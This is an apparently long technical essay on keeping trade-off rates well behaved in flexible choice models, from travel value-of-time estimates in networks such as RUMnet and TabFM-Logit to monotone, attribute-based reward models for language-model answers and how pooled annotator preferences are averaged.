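Computer scientists often make a network smoother by penalising the size of its derivatives regardless of their sign. When Feng and colleagues did this in the large Chicago sample, the penalty flattened the demand curves, which reduced the share of correct responses, in one version from 88.8% to 70.6%. The penalty on signs also reduced accuracy once they made λ very large.

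### Building random utility into the architecture

A network can obey random utility theory and still produce negative values of time. The network with separate utilities is an independent-noise model, since each option has one fixed utility plus Gumbel noise, but without a penalty it produced negative values for 4% to 6% of trips. This can happen because the theory requires people to choose the option with the highest utility but doesn't require that utility falls as cost rises.

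The same is true of much more general designs. Aouad and Désir built RUMnet to represent the whole class of random utility models rather than only those with independent noise. They start from McFadden's idea that choices look random because the analyst cannot see everything. A train may be crowded, or a traveller may dislike driving at night. RUMnet has K small networks that each turn an option's recorded attributes x into a possible set of unrecorded ones, ε_i(x), and K more that do the same for the chooser's characteristics z, giving ν_j(z). One shared network U then computes a utility for each of the K² combinations. The model's choice probability is the average

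P(x from A) = (1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j e^(U(x, ε_i(x), z, ν_j(z))) / Σ_{y in A} e^(U(y, ε_i(y), z, ν_j(z))),

where A is the set of available options. With K = 5, RUMnet averages the predictions of 25 logit models.

Aouad and Désir prove an approximation theorem for random utility models whose attributes lie in a bounded, closed range and whose utility function is bounded and uniformly continuous. For any such model and any tolerance η above zero, some RUMnet matches every choice probability to within η, for every chooser and every set of options up to a fixed size. They replace the random utility with a finite sample of utility functions and approximate each function with a network closely enough that few pairs of options change order. They then smooth the result with Gumbel noise, as McFadden and Kenneth Train did in their 2000 proof that mixtures of logits can approximate any random utility model.

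They also prove the converse, that a random utility model can approximate any RUMnet arbitrarily closely. Each term in a RUMnet's average describes a chooser who picks the option with the highest noisy utility, so the average describes a population of such choosers. RUMnets can therefore fit all choice behavior consistent with random utility theory and, up to an arbitrarily small error, only that behavior.

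The theorem is too general to guarantee a trade-off rate. In the general theory, a population is a distribution over rankings, and a ranking may put the more expensive of two otherwise identical trips first. A network that can approximate every random utility model can also approximate a model that includes such rankings. Each of RUMnet's K² utility functions has its own trade-off rates, and the architecture does not constrain their signs.

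Even if every component has a sensible constant rate, the average may not have one. Suppose half the choosers value an hour at $18 and half at $36, and both groups put the same weight on cost. Computing the rate from the derivatives of the average choice probability gives each group a weight proportional to how strongly its own probability responds to a small change in utility. If both groups are about equally likely to choose either option, the result is $27 an hour. With the same preferences, the result falls to $21 if the $36 group is nearly certain of its choice and responds only a fifth as strongly as the other group.

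The components may not be recoverable from the data either. Aouad and Désir note that even simple mixtures of logits may not be identified, meaning that different sets of utilities and group sizes can produce the same choice probabilities. In their simulations, the fitted utilities correlated strongly with the true ones. That is encouraging for predictions, but a fitted utility with the ripple from the cost example would also correlate strongly with the true one.

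The random utility structure improved accuracy. RUMnet predicted 79.3% of Swissmetro choices correctly, slightly more than TasteNet. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and uses no utilities, predicted 77.6%. On a larger dataset of Expedia hotel searches, where people chose among up to 39 options, RUMnet predicted 42.5% of choices correctly and the random forest 30.9%, about the same as the logit.

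*RUM-NN* (Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow, 2025) relaxes a different assumption, the Gumbel noise implicit in networks that end in a softmax. It draws noise from any distribution the modeller picks, adds it to the utilities and finds the option with the highest total, repeating this many times to estimate the choice probabilities. The noise can be correlated between options, so an unobserved factor can make both the train and the bus attractive on the same day. With linear utilities and independent Gumbel noise, RUM-NN reproduced the ordinary logit, and relaxing those assumptions improved its predictions. In the linear version, the trade-off rate is still a single ratio of weights. The nonlinear version adds fully connected layers, and a richer noise distribution does not constrain their slopes.

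### Keeping a simple model's rate inside a flexible one

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, offer the strongest guarantee so far. They begin with two foundation models for tables, TabPFN and Mitra, which are large networks pretrained on many datasets. Given a table of past choices, these models predict new ones without further training.

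Both models predict choices well but often imply economically implausible behavior. One of the study's datasets records 6,362 choices among wearable devices that differ in price, functions and security labels. When Wang, Sun and colleagues raised a device's price slightly, TabPFN's predicted probability of choosing it fell in only 40.8% of test cases. TabPFN also implied a willingness to pay of −$10.50 for extra functions, whereas a logit gave +$42.30. For one of the three devices, TabPFN predicted that a 10% price increase would raise market share by 4.4 percentage points, while the logit predicted a fall of 4.8 points.

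Their remedy, TabFM-Logit, adds the foundation model's forecast to a logit as a correction. The utility of option k is

V_k(x) = β · x_k + g_k(q(x)),

where β · x_k is the weighted sum of the option's attributes, q(x) is the list of choice probabilities that the foundation model predicts, and g is a small network. They fit the model in two stages. First they set g to zero and fit β as in an ordinary logit, writing each weight that should be negative as −e^θ. Then they freeze β and fit only g.

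They prove that this procedure preserves the logit's trade-off rates exactly, provided that q stays fixed when the analyst varies an attribute. The derivative of V_k with respect to attribute a of option k is

∂V_k/∂x_a = β_a + Σ_j (∂g_k/∂q_j)(∂q_j/∂x_a).

If q is fixed, every ∂q_j/∂x_a is zero and only β_a remains. The trade-off rate between attributes a and b is therefore β_a/β_b, regardless of what the foundation model predicts or what shape g takes.

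A second proof explains why they do not fit β and g together. Suppose that q reveals the cost of each option exactly, so that some continuous function κ_k gives cost_k = κ_k(q), and suppose that g is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. Then for any number c,

(β_cost + c) × cost_k + [g_k(q) − c κ_k(q)] = β_cost × cost_k + g_k(q).

The left side has a different weight on cost but the same utility, so it makes the same predictions and has the same loss. If β_cost is −0.10 and c is 0.08, the weight becomes −0.02. With a weight of −0.03 on each minute, the value of time that an analyst reads from the weights jumps from $18 to $90 an hour, although no prediction changes. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the result depends on where training starts. Validation on held-out data doesn't help, since the predictions are the same there too. A small penalty on the size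 of the parameters would pick out one solution, but for reasons unrelated to travellers' preferences.

The experimental results are mostly consistent with this account. On Swissmetro, the ordinary logit gave a value of 91.6 francs per hour, and TabFM-Logit gave exactly the same value. Across ten resampled training sets, the standard deviation was 4.7 francs. When Wang, Sun and colleagues trained both parts together, the value fell to between 66 and 74 francs per hour. On the two travel datasets, the weight on cost shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 when averaged over runs, and by a factor of as much as 10 in individual runs.

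A simpler joint model, which added only the logarithm of each forecast probability to the utility, produced worse trade-off rates. Its weight on cost reached zero in 16 of 50 runs, leaving the rates undefined. On Swissmetro with TabPFN this happened in nine of ten runs, and the remaining run gave a value of 1.2 francs per hour. The simpler model was still 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate than TabFM-Logit, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked it.

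The second theorem shows how joint training can go wrong, but it cannot be used to predict when. A separate statistical model that predicted cost from the forecasts explained 27% to 54% of the variation in cost on the travel datasets and 77% to 96% on the wearables data. Yet the wearables weight was not the least stable. It roughly doubled, while the weights on the travel data collapsed, so stability must depend on more than how well cost can be recovered from the forecasts. The theorem also assumes that cost can be recovered exactly, which was not true of any of the datasets.

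### The price in accuracy

On new choices, including choices by people who were already in the training data, TabFM-Logit was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model alone. A fairer test uses people or households that are absent from the training data:

| Dataset | Logit | Mitra alone | TabFM-Logit with Mitra | TabPFN alone | TabFM-Logit with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
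| Swissmetro | 64.8% | 69.8% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| London trips | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Wearables | 62.8% | 67.1% | 66.1% | 67.0% | 66.4% |

In the test on new people, TabFM-Logit beat the logit in every case and never trailed the foundation model by more than one point. On Swissmetro, its accuracy advantage over the logit was 6 to 7 points, compared with 11 to 13 points in the earlier results, where the same respondents appeared in both training and test data. Much of the larger gain came from having seen other answers by the same person.

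Other models that keep the signs right were less accurate than TabFM-Logit in the study's tests on new choices. TasteNet still beat the logit on all three datasets, but a monotone network reached only 52.6% on the London trips, compared with the logit's 70.8%. Wang, Sun and colleagues also trained a logit to imitate the foundation models' forecasts, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of an ordinary logit's. The extra accuracy evidently comes from patterns that a linear utility cannot represent, so the model has to capture them in a part that the constraints leave free.

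### When the flexible part responds

The guarantee depends on keeping the forecast q fixed. If an analyst asks what happens when a ticket costs 10% more, the logit part uses the new price, but the foundation model's forecast still describes the old one. TabFM-Logit therefore predicts a change in market share in the same direction as the logit does, but only 48% to 90% as large. The correction has pushed many probabilities closer to 0 or 1, where the same change in utility moves them less.

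Wang, Sun and colleagues also ran the foundation model again at the new price. On Swissmetro, the predicted changes in market share became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large. Across the travel datasets, the value of time for the median observation differed from the logit's value by 10% to 38%, depending on the travel option and the foundation model. In some cases, the difference exceeded 1,000% for a tenth of observations. For London car trips, the response to cost had the wrong sign in eight of ten runs. Blending the old and new forecasts reduced the typical drift, but the researchers have no tested rule for how much to blend.

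This limits what the theorem guarantees about the complete model. A trade-off rate is supposed to show which exchanges leave utility unchanged. The complete model would compare two different tickets by running the foundation model on each, so the result would depend on rates that include the correction's response. The preserved rate describes those comparisons only if the forecast is the same for both tickets. Wang, Sun and colleagues say that a guarantee for the responsive version would probably require constraints on the foundation model.

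### A well-behaved rate can still be wrong

Constraints can ensure the right signs, and two-stage fitting makes the trade-off rate as stable as that of the simple model it comes from. Whether the rate reflects people's actual trade-offs depends on which attributes that model includes and the functional form of their effects. If the first-stage logit misestimates how people trade time for money, the correction in TabFM-Logit cannot repair the error.

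Suppose utility falls by 0.03 per minute and 0.10 per dollar, but slower trains are also less comfortable, and the survey data omit comfort. If the discomfort that comes with each extra minute lowers utility by another 0.02, a logit will estimate a weight of −0.05 per minute and value an hour at $30 instead of $18. The sign is right, retraining gives the same answer, and predictions are good as long as slow trains remain uncomfortable. But an official who uses the figure to assess a faster train that is no more comfortable will overstate the value of the time saved by two thirds.

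Real estimates differ by more than that. Haj Yahia and colleagues obtained these median values of time, in francs an hour, from a single survey:

| Model | Train | Swissmetro | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 101.0 | 83.4 | 200.2 |
| Fully connected network, with penalty | 24.9 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| Network with separate utilities, with penalty | 63.1 | 47.1 | 107.0 |

At most 1.5% of the values behind any of these medians are negative, and the models' test accuracies differ by at most about three percentage points. Yet the highest value for the train is four times the lowest. Haj Yahia and colleagues suspect that the logit's values are too high because its utilities are linear. Wang, Sun and colleagues found a similar gap on the London data, where a logit gave a value of £19.80 for an hour on public transport and TasteNet gave a median of £8.30. The first stage could use a more flexible model,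 and they show that their theorem would then preserve each person's TasteNet rate. The modeller would still have to decide which of the two specifications to believe.

Estimates from earlier studies help only a little in choosing between models. Wang, Wang and Zhao judged their median of about $27 an hour plausible because a review of such studies had put the value of time at 21% to 254% of the hourly wage. They applied those percentages to the average American wage, although their respondents lived in Singapore, and got a range of roughly $6 to $70. That range excludes negative values and values in the thousands, but it is too wide to settle a fourfold disagreement between models whose signs are all correct.

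## Applying the method to reward models for written answers

A travel survey records the price and duration of every trip, so choice modellers start with known attributes. Written answers have no recorded attributes, so a developer who wants to constrain a reward model in the same way must first decide which qualities of an answer to treat as attributes, then find a way to measure them. The rest of the design carries over with few changes, and most of its parts already exist separately.

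### A constrained reward model, step by step

First, the developer scores each answer on several attributes, such as accuracy, harmlessness and clarity, using scales on which higher is always better. An answer can be too short or too long, so the developer can split length into two attributes, enough detail and freedom from padding.

Second, a small network M combines the attribute scores a₁, a₂, … into a single score s = M(a₁, a₂, …). The developer makes M monotone, like the networks for travel choices, so raising one attribute score while holding the others fixed never lowers s.

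Third, the developer fits M to pairwise comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Fourth, the developer computes the trade-off rate between two attributes as the ratio of M's derivatives at a given answer. Suppose the fitted score is −1.2 × errors − 0.05 × minutes². At 3 minutes of reading time, the slope in minutes is −0.3, so the trade-off rate is 4 minutes per error. At 6 minutes, the slope is −0.6 and the rate is 2 minutes per error. These rates hold only for small changes. Removing a whole error from a 3-minute answer offsets only 2.7 extra minutes, because each added minute lowers the score more than the one before.

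### The parts that exist

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) builds a linear version of this design. It prompts a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as factuality and readability, and adds the answer's length as a 14th attribute. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the differences between two answers' attributes. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the attributes, and the weights can be positive or negative. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaces the hand-written list with attributes that an algorithm finds, and reports comparable performance with the same number of attributes and better performance with more.

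The closest existing design is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. An 8-billion-parameter language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings, after an adjustment for verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues train the linear layer on ratings, freeze it, and fit the gate to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

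ArmoRM thus resembles TasteNet, the travel model in which a network supplies the weights of a linear utility. The prompt replaces the traveller's characteristics, and the trade-off rate between two adjusted ratings is the ratio of their weights. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model whose language model it reuses. Part of the gain may come from additional training data, but the linear structure did not make the model inaccurate.

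Researchers have also fitted nonlinear monotone networks to comparisons in work unrelated to chatbots. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) studies how to find good designs when each trial is expensive, as in engineering a protein that must be both stable and accessible to solvents. A decision maker compares pairs of measured results, and several networks with exponentiated weights learn the utility function behind the choices. The method found better designs than earlier methods, and much of the improvement came from monotonicity.

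They cite a 1997 theorem by Joseph Sill that monotone networks can approximate any continuous, bounded monotone function with bounded partial derivatives as closely as desired. The theorem limits the error in the utility but not in its slopes. A monotone staircase can stay close to a smooth ramp and still have a slope of zero on every step, so the theorem does not guarantee an accurate trade-off rate. They also assume that utility depends only on the measured results, which is a much stronger assumption for prose than for proteins.

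*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) applies the same constraint to human evaluators. It assumes only that an evaluator's overall score never falls when the score on one criterion rises, and uses conference reviews with three criteria as an example. Its model learns from evaluators' scores, whereas a reward model usually learns from choices between answers.

Many other systems with several attributes set their trade-off rates by assumption. The methods compared in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) transform an answer's criterion scores in different ways, but all then average them with equal weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train an ordinary reward score and a set of attribute ratings on one shared network. One version of their model uses the average of the ratings, so a point of verbosity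 counts as much as a point of coherence. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies an increasing function to rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness before combining them. Transforming each reward separately changes the trade-off rates, so the developer's choice of function helps to set them, whereas applying an increasing function to the total score would not change them.

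As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published trade-off rates from a reward model with a monotone utility network over measured attributes. Any claim that such rates would stay stable when developers retrain the model, or would match the trade-offs people accept, is therefore an extrapolation from travel surveys.

### Another kind of monotonicity

Two papers from 2025 use "monotone" in a different sense, to describe how a model responds to new data. Suppose a developer adds a comparison in which an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. It seems natural to expect retraining to raise A's score, or at least not lower it.

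*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that a comparison favouring an answer can lower that answer's score, even in a linear model with two attributes. Suppose answer A has attributes (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1). If the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.4, A scores 0.5, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.4. An annotator then prefers A to B, and the only way to narrow B's lead is to reduce the first weight. If that weight falls to 0.3, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.6. A is now closer to B, but its own score has fallen and it ranks below C, which was not in the new comparison.

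This model is monotone in its attributes because both weights stay positive throughout, but it violates monotonicity in the other sense. Conversely, earlier work proved that a Bradley–Terry model that gives every answer its own free score satisfies the second kind of monotonicity. That model has no attributes, however, and can score an inaccurate answer above an accurate one.

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove a weaker guarantee for a broad class of methods that includes training with the Bradley–Terry loss. It applies when training has reached a strict local minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Adding a comparison with a very small weight ε then changes the preferred answer's lead over the other by approximately

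ε × k × vᵀH⁻¹v,

where k is a positive number that depends on the loss, v is the gradient of the lead with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Since H is positive definite, the lead grows whenever v is not zero. They also give a condition under which the preferred answer's own score cannot fall, but it concerns a matrix with a row for every possible answer, and they consider it highly unlikely to hold for language models. In their experiments with six Llama models, the preferred answer's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell after a training step.

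Fageot and colleagues prove the stronger property for linear models that meet a condition on the matrix of dot products between the answers' attribute vectors. For every λ above zero, adding λ to each diagonal entry and inverting the result must give a matrix with no positive entries off the diagonal and a positive sum in each row. The condition holds when the attributes sort answers into separate categories. It fails in the example with A and B because B's row in the inverse is proportional to (−2, 1 + λ), which has a negative sum when λ is below 1. The condition can easily fail in the same way for graded attributes such as accuracy, since one answer can have twice as much of an attribute as another.

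A constrained reward model would thus probably lack this second property. This would matter to annotators who expect their vote to help the answer they chose, but it matters less for trade-off rates, which depend only on differences between scores.

### The nearest thing to published rates

Go and colleagues did not calculate trade-off rates, but they published the weights from which anyone can. They fitted their model to the same human choices about a chatbot's helpfulness twice, using GPT-3.5 to rate the attributes in one version and Flan-T5, a smaller model, in the other. Dividing the weight on factuality by each of the other weights gives these rates, in standard deviations:

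| One standard deviation of factuality is worth | Ratings by GPT-3.5 | Ratings by Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Helpfulness | 0.76 | 6.1 |
| Attention to context | 4.3 | 0.54 |
| Readability | 1.02 | −1.9 |

Both versions use the same choices, but only the first rate is similar in both. Some of the difference arises because one standard deviation of GPT-3.5's ratings may not equal one standard deviation of Flan-T5's. But a difference in units can't explain why the sign for readability changes. All 13 rating scales run from bad to good, yet two of the weights are negative in the GPT-3.5 version and three are negative in the Flan-T5 version.

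A monotone constraint would rule out the negative weights, but the resulting rates might still not be useful. If the best-fitting weight on readability is −0.12, a constrained fit will tend to push it toward zero, which leads to the same extreme rates as in the travel models.

The model's performance is little help in choosing between sets of weights. Go and colleagues used the model's score to pick the best of 16 answers, then asked another language model, Claude 2, whether that answer was better than a random one. With Flan-T5's ratings, the full model's picks won 74% of the time. Picks based only on the helpfulness rating won 71% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, even though that rating had a weight of just 0.037 in the full model.

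The design makes scores more stable. When Go and colleagues trained two models of each type on separate halves of the data, the two attribute models agreed with each other much more than the two conventional reward models did, and 500 comparisons were enough for consistent scores. The scores seem to depend more on the choice of rater than on the sample of comparisons.

### What people reward in practice

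*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) provides better evidence on people's own weights. It analyzes 29,347 responses from PRISM, a public dataset. In late 2023, 1,396 participants rated how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then held conversations with chatbots. Up to four language models, from a set of 21, answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every response from 1 to 100.

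Chen and colleagues computed 12 features from the text of each response. They designed seven to approximate the attributes in the survey. The other five, including length and refusal language, did not correspond to any survey attribute. They then compared responses to the same prompt, adjusting for the other features, the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen.

Length had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusal language, including disclaimers such as "as an AI", was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower. Phrases of caution had almost no association with ratings, at 0.05 points.

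They also looked at later turns, where participants rated two responses from the same model. The weights from the opening turn predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, against 50% by chance. When Chen and colleagues re-estimated the weights on those later pairs, all of them shrank:

| Feature | Weight, opening turn | Weight, later turns | Worth in length, opening turn | Worth in length, later turns |
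|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 1.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance | 3.69 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Refusal language | −2.14 | −0.81 | −0.38 | −0.44 |

The last two columns divide each weight by the weight on length. If a standard deviation means about the same in both settings, the rates for relevance and refusal changed by less than 15%, even though the weights used to calculate them fell by more than 60%. The rate for coherence rose by more than half. This is modest evidence that trade-off rates can carry over to new choices better than the weights do.

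These are associations, and the length result needs particular caution. The median response had 57 words, and the dataset's creators had capped the length, so a longer response may have been more complete. A reward model that applied the same weight to answers of 2,000 words would be extrapolating far beyond the data. If a developer instead required brevity to count as a benefit, data like these would drive the weight on length to zero and leave every trade-off rate measured in length undefined.

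The features also leave much of the variation in ratings unexplained. Knowing which model wrote a response and where it appeared accounted for 19.5% of the variation within a conversation, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%. A model based on decision trees, which can capture nonlinear effects, was only 0.76 percentage points more accurate on pairs from new conversations than a linear model trained on the same comparisons.

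### Attributes that are themselves judgments

Somebody must judge whether a written answer is accurate or clear, whereas a ticket's price requires no judgment. Human ratings are expensive, and Zhang and colleagues note that good ones are hard to collect at scale and that ratings from language models are often poor. Developers still rely on models. For example, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses a dataset whose labels come from model review.

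Go and colleagues print some of GPT-3.5's ratings, which show how one attribute can affect the rating of another. A long answer said that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century, and GPT-3.5 rated it 0.28 standard deviations above average for factuality and far above average for detail. A shorter answer that named Bernini as the painter got −0.85 for factuality. The single word "Robots", a fair if unhelpful answer to a question about what one can create with Java, got −0.57. Today's models check facts much better than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, but any remaining tendency to mistake detail for accuracy would distort the trade-off rate between the two.

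Even random measurement error biases the estimated trade-off rate. Suppose one mistake in an answer is really worth 4 minutes of reading time, reading time is measured exactly, and half the variation in measured accuracy is noise. If accuracy and reading time are unrelated, a linear model will roughly halve the weight on accuracy, so a mistake will seem to be worth about 2 minutes. If accurate answers also tend to be longer, the weight on length will include some of the effect of accuracy.

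In the PRISM data, such errors appear to be large when the measures are crude. Chen and colleagues approximated factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words. This count was almost unrelated to how factual and informative participants found a response (0.01 on a standardised scale), and length was more strongly related (0.09). Only two of the seven designed features clearly matched the perception they were meant to approximate.

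The choice of measure also changed whether people appeared to act on their stated priorities. With the text features, participants who called an attribute important did not reliably reward it more (the average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08). When Chen and colleagues replaced each text feature with other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response, the effect rose to 0.93 points, with a standard error of 0.23. A trade-off rate that seems not to match people's priorities may therefore reflect a poor measure of the attribute.

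### Attributes that move together

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's 19 ratings correlate highly with verbosity. In PRISM, models that participants saw as strong on one attribute tended to be seen as strong on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. At that correlation, the standard error of each weight in a regression with two attributes is about 2.6 times what it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated. The regression can then show that the two attributes together matter without showing how much each contributes, which is needed to estimate a trade-off rate.

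More data would shrink the standard errors but would not make the trade-off rates easier to interpret. A trade-off rate is defined by comparing answers that differ in two attributes and match in all others. Adding a false claim to an answer makes it less accurate, but usually less helpful too. Holding helpfulness fixed requires comparing the original answer with one that contains the false claim but makes up for the lost helpfulness in some other way, and such an answer may not exist.

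In the GPT-3.5 version of Go and colleagues' model, the weights are 0.187 on factuality, 0.246 on helpfulness and 0.184 on readability. With everything else fixed, one standard deviation of factuality offsets 1.02 standard deviations of readability. If losing one standard deviation of factuality also lowers helpfulness by half a standard deviation, the total loss is 0.187 + 0.5 × 0.246 = 0.310, equivalent to losing 1.68 standard deviations of readability. A writer deciding whether to correct an error when doing so makes the answer less readable needs the second figure, which depends on the same weights and on how attributes change together when somebody edits an answer.

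ArmoRM's adjustment for verbosity raises a related difficulty because it sets the trade-off rate between verbosity and other qualities from a correlation in a reference dataset, whatever annotators think of long answers. Before applying the gate's weights, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract λ times the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing λ so that the adjusted rating has no correlation with verbosity in that dataset. If the gate puts all its weight on correctness and λ = 0.5, two points of verbosity cancel one point of correctness.

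### Adding a free text term

No list of attributes captures everything that makes an answer good. An obvious remedy is to add a second network h that reads the full text through its embedding e, the list of numbers by which a language model represents it:

s = M(a₁, a₂, …) + h(e).

If an embedding predicts the attributes, h can absorb part of their effect, just as a flexible correction absorbed part of the effect of cost when researchers trained it together with a logit. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what simple classifiers can recover from the embeddings inside reward models. With the best model, the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless answers 90.9% of the time. For correctness, accuracy ranged from about 59% to 75% across the models tested. The results for complexity are harder to interpret, because several quite different models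 have exactly the same accuracy, also 90.9%, which may mean that their classifiers always chose the more common label. The harmlessness result alone shows that an unconstrained h could absorb much of a harm attribute's effect.

Fitting M first and freezing it would preserve the rates inside M, as two-stage training did for travel, but only while h's output stays fixed. A ticket's price can change without changing the rest of the trip, but removing an error from an answer means rewriting it, which changes e. The rate that governs training then includes any resulting change in h's output, which no constraint on M controls.

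ArmoRM avoids this problem by giving its flexible gate only the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so the gate can favour one of them only through the ratings. However, the score does not reflect any quality that the 19 ratings miss.

### One prompt and many prompts

Letting the weights vary with the prompt is also realistic. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. On controversial topics, the weight on relevance was 1.43 points lower and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. An answer on these topics would therefore need less extra length to make up for refusal language. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, warns that summarising ArmoRM by any single direction in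 its embedding would be misleading, because the gate changes that direction from prompt to prompt. A developer could report a rate for each kind of prompt, but each rate would be estimated from fewer comparisons.

Trade-offs between prompts are even harder to determine. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons within prompts cannot show whether a mediocre medical answer is better than a good recipe. Developers face this question when they use a reward model to select the best answers from a large pool for training data.

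Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the consequences by training otherwise identical models with and without information about each prompt's average rating, then having each model select the top 30% of answers across 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without that information ordered slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a five-point scale. In a separate experiment, a Bradley–Terry model's selection was 0.180 points worse than that of a model trained on average ratings. A constrained reward model that uses only attributes would have no free constant for each prompt, but only because its designer assumed there was none.

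Removing the constants would not determine how to weigh improvements on different prompts, because the fitted score is utility divided by a noise scale that cancels only in comparisons within a prompt. Suppose an error lowers utility by 2 in a recipe and by 10 in advice about drug doses, but annotators judge medical answers less reliably, so the noise scale is 1 for the recipe and 10 for the medical advice. The fitted weights are then 2 for the recipe and 1 for the medical advice, and training on the combined score would favor removing an error from a recipe even if that added a dosing error. Disagreement among annotators can have the same effect, since it also makes their choices harder to predict.

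## The objection from pooling people who differ

The trade-off rates in a reward model fitted to many people's choices are internally consistent, but they may not match any one person's rates. If some annotators would accept 2 extra minutes of reading to avoid an error and others would accept 8, the fitted rate could be 3 or 7, depending on which comparisons the developers collected. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this bias. Constraining the signs of the model's coefficients does not remove it either, since every annotator may already dislike both errors and long answers.

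### How the standard fit averages people

In one case, we can say exactly what the fit converges to. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, suppose that each annotator has a personal vector β of weights on the attributes. The difference X between two answers' attributes varies from pair to pair, and the annotator picks the first answer with probability σ(X·β), where X·β is the weighted sum of the differences. Developers ignore the variation in β and fit a single vector b.

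At the minimum of the usual loss, the derivative is zero, which means that

E[ σ(X·b) X ] = E[ σ(X·β) X ].

The left side averages over pairs of answers, and the right side averages over pairs and annotators.

Now suppose X is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts, states that E[f(X) X] = Σ E[∇f(X)] for any smooth function f that does not grow too fast. The gradient of σ(X·b) is σ′(X·b) b. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling Σ gives

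E[σ′(X·b)] b = E[ w(β) β ], where w(β) is the average of σ′(X·β) over pairs.

The factor in front of b is positive, so b points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's vectors. Trade-off rates are ratios of weights, so they depend only on b's direction.

Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), w(β) is the average variance of that person's choices. A pair on which the person picks each answer half the time contributes 0.25 to the average, and a pair on which they pick one answer 99% of the time contributes 0.0099. The fit therefore gives less weight to people with firm preferences.

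When the differences are normal, firm annotators keep their influence on the fit, but becoming firmer adds almost nothing to it. For a long vector β, w(β) shrinks in proportion to 1 over the length of β, so the length of w(β)β levels off (at about 0.40 if the differences are standard normal) instead of falling to zero. This discount is milder than the one described by Aouad and colleagues, who write that, in the limit, the fit ignores the firmest annotators.

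That cap can still cause the option with the lower average utility to get the higher score. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer option A by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer option B by M units. With M = 3, B's average utility is 0.2 higher. But the larger group picks A 73% of the time and the smaller group picks it 5% of the time, so A wins 52.6% of the choices and gets the higher score. With M = 100, B's average utility is 29.3 higher, and A still wins 51.2% of the choices.

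### Two groups and three averages

Suppose half the annotators have weights (4, 1) on accuracy and brevity, and the other half have weights (1, 2). One unit of accuracy is then worth 4 units of brevity to the first group and 0.5 to the second.

To find the standard fit when attribute differences are independent and standard normal, replace the logistic function with a normal curve that has the same slope at zero, σ(z) ≈ Φ(z√(π/8)). Its derivative is a normal density with variance 8/π. Since X·β is normal with variance |β|², the average of that density is

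w(β) ≈ 0.25 / √(1 + π|β|²/8).

The squared lengths are 4² + 1² = 17 and 1² + 2² = 5, so the discount factors are 0.090 and 0.145. The fitted vector is then proportional to

0.090 × (4, 1) + 0.145 × (1, 2) = (0.505, 0.380),

for a rate of 1.33. Numerical integration without the approximation gives 1.34.

| Method | Units of brevity per unit of accuracy |
|---|---|
| First group's own rate | 4 |
| Second group's own rate | 0.5 |
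| Ratio of the average weights, 2.5 / 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Average of the two groups' rates | 2.25 |
| Standard fit | about 1.33 |

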